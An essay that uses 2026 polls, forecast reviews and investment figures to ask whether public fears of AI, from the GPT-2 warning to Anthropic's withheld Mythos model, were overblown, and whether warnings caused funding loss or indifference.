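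YouGov's April poll also asked about 15 specific effects of AI. Misleading fake video and audio ranked first, with 63 per cent of people very concerned, while 56 per cent were very concerned about political propaganda. Crime, the category closest to Anthropic's worry about Mythos, ranked second from last at 39 per cent. OpenAI had warned about fake content and disinformation in 2019, but by 2026 people had many other ways to learn about them, so their concern is poor evidence that the warning influenced them.

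Worry about jobs is a better explanation for the recent rise. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 30 per cent of workers were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. Pew found that 71 per cent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Among adults under 30, that share rose from 61 to 73 per cent. General concern about AI also rose most in this age group, with 39 per cent more concerned than excited in 2024 and 55 per cent in June 2026. Over the same two years, concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56 to 47 per cent. News of a dangerous model reaches all ages, so it doesn't easily explain why young people became more worried while people approaching retirement became less worried.

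Company leaders can raise fears about jobs without withholding anything. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* describes an Anthropic report with three scenarios for the economy. In the most extreme scenario, nearly one in five knowledge workers is without a job by 2030.

People who use AI regularly tend to view it more positively. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of frequent users. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for party, age, education, income and other differences. They found no such gap between people who had heard a lot about AI and those who had heard little.

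Critics of withholding could take this to mean that access calms people, but people who dislike AI may avoid it, and people denied Mythos could still use many other models. Some specific worries were also about equally common among frequent users and non-users. In the summer survey, 69 per cent of frequent users and 68 per cent of non-users expected AI to be bad for privacy, and 57 and 58 per cent expected it to be bad for jobs.

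### What the fear should be measured against

A critic who calls a fear unwarranted has to compare it with the danger, and the simplest measure of danger is the harm seen so far. By that measure the headlines about GPT-2 were overblown, since most of the misuse OpenAI had feared came with later systems, according to Jack Clark. But past harm is a poor guide to disasters that are rare or not yet possible, and the record goes out of date as models gain new abilities.

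Another way is to ask whether people have generally expected too much of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that expecting their six-month predictions to come true within 6 to 18 months would have worked well.

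Forecasts about mathematics show how large the errors could be. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem the month before, though the result still awaited formal validation. Todd had an interest in concluding that forecasts had been too slow, because critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype in an earlier article. But he also scored his own forecasts, and most of those he got wrong had predicted slower progress than occurred.

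YouGov's April poll suggests that much of the public expected AI to improve very little. 26 per cent thought AI was already better than professionals at scientific research, and only 28 per cent thought it would be in ten years. For creating software, the figures were 34 and 37 per cent.

But people who underestimate AI progress don't necessarily underestimate its danger. Suppose someone expects AI to become an expert hacker in 2030 and sees a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous attack in the following year. If the model arrives in 2026, the date was wrong by four years, but the 10 per cent could still be right. It might be too low because companies and governments have had less time to prepare, or too high because defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws first. The danger depends on who uses the model, what they want and how well others are protected, which a mathematics score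 doesn't measure.

In Todd's own results, for example, most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026, even though they underestimated what it could do.

The forecasts are a reason to pay attention when a developer says a certain ability is coming soon. They give less reason to accept the developer's view of how much harm will follow, or how soon, as OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 showed.

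Comparing the public with people who work on AI every day has similar limits. For *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic surveyed its own staff and the American public. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives the samples as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, both surveyed in August. Among staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. In a September survey, 44 per cent of the public expected this.

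Employees and the public largely agreed about AI's current abilities but disagreed about how soon it would improve. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Nine in ten employees expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38 per cent of the public.

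One assumption behind the hype criticism now looks dated. In 2019 The Verge described the public as badly mistaken about what AI could do, and critics worried that people would think it was far more powerful than it was. By 2026 the public's view of current AI was close to that of the people who build it, and the public expected much less from future AI than they did.

But the staff are not neutral judges. They work for a company whose value depends on what people think AI will do, and they may share one another's enthusiasm. The survey's main findings also concern abilities, jobs and unemployment, not hacking or catastrophe, so they can't show whether people are too afraid of a model like Mythos. They suggest, though, that better information might not reassure people. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and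 that this link was about equally strong in both groups. If more Americans came to share the staff's expectations, many of them would probably worry more about jobs.

The public has therefore not generally overestimated AI, but not every fear was justified. Someone who worried in 2019 that GPT-2 itself would wreck society was too worried. It was reasonable to fear in April 2026 that criminals with unrestricted access to Mythos would break into many more computers, because the model could write working attacks on widely used software.

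### The predicted collapse in funding and trust

Some of the researchers who complained about hype in 2019 feared an "AI winter". The Verge asked whether undue public worry might also lead to less meaningful research. These were worries more than forecasts, since nobody gave a date or an amount, but the opposite happened.

In March 2026, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft were planning to spend a combined $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government. Truthdig later reported that these four companies and Oracle would together make more than $800 billion in capital investments that year, and that Anthropic had gone public at a value of $1.5 trillion. Todd notes that superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that it was already $100 billion in July.

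Alarm about AI did not stop investment in it, and may have helped attract some. Truthdig, a magazine critical of the industry, points out that Anthropic told investors its models would soon match top human experts in most professions, a claim that frightens workers as well as exciting shareholders.

This doesn't fully answer the researchers of 2019. Companies are spending mostly on their own data centres and products, which does little for a university group that can't afford to run a large model. The researchers' theory that broken promises would bring on an AI winter, in which the field would lose its funding, also hasn't really been tested, because the technology improved faster than most people expected.

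Trust has not collapsed either, but it was never high. Rutgers found the same 46 per cent overall confidence in August 2026 as in late 2024, and Pew's measure of concern has barely changed since 2023. Public resistance has grown most against data centres, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones by the time Annenberg published its summer survey. Those pauses could slow the industry, but fear of dangerous models is not an obvious cause of the resistance, because Annenberg found no matching change in what people expected from AI in general.

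### Whether repeated warnings make people indifferent

Other critics had the opposite worry, that people will learn to ignore warnings if the field keeps issuing them. If this had already happened on a large scale, concern should have fallen as the warnings accumulated. But Pew's figure for concern stayed between 50 and 52 per cent from 2023 to 2026, and it rose among young people.

However, a steady level of concern is hard to interpret. People may have stopped reacting to warnings while new worries about jobs kept overall concern up. The Annenberg survey may have shown no change after Mythos because people ignored the news, never heard it, or found that it fitted what they already believed. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people after each major warning whether they had heard it, believed it and done anything about it.

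What people do matters more than how worried they tell pollsters they are. Despite the publicity about GPT-2, none of the readers who commented on its articles in Kreps and McCain's experiment wrote that a machine might have written them, so the warning about GPT-2 had apparently not changed how they read. The Mythos warning was aimed largely at people who maintain software, and many of them acted on it. Where flaws stayed unpatched, the reason seems more likely to be a shortage of people than indifference.
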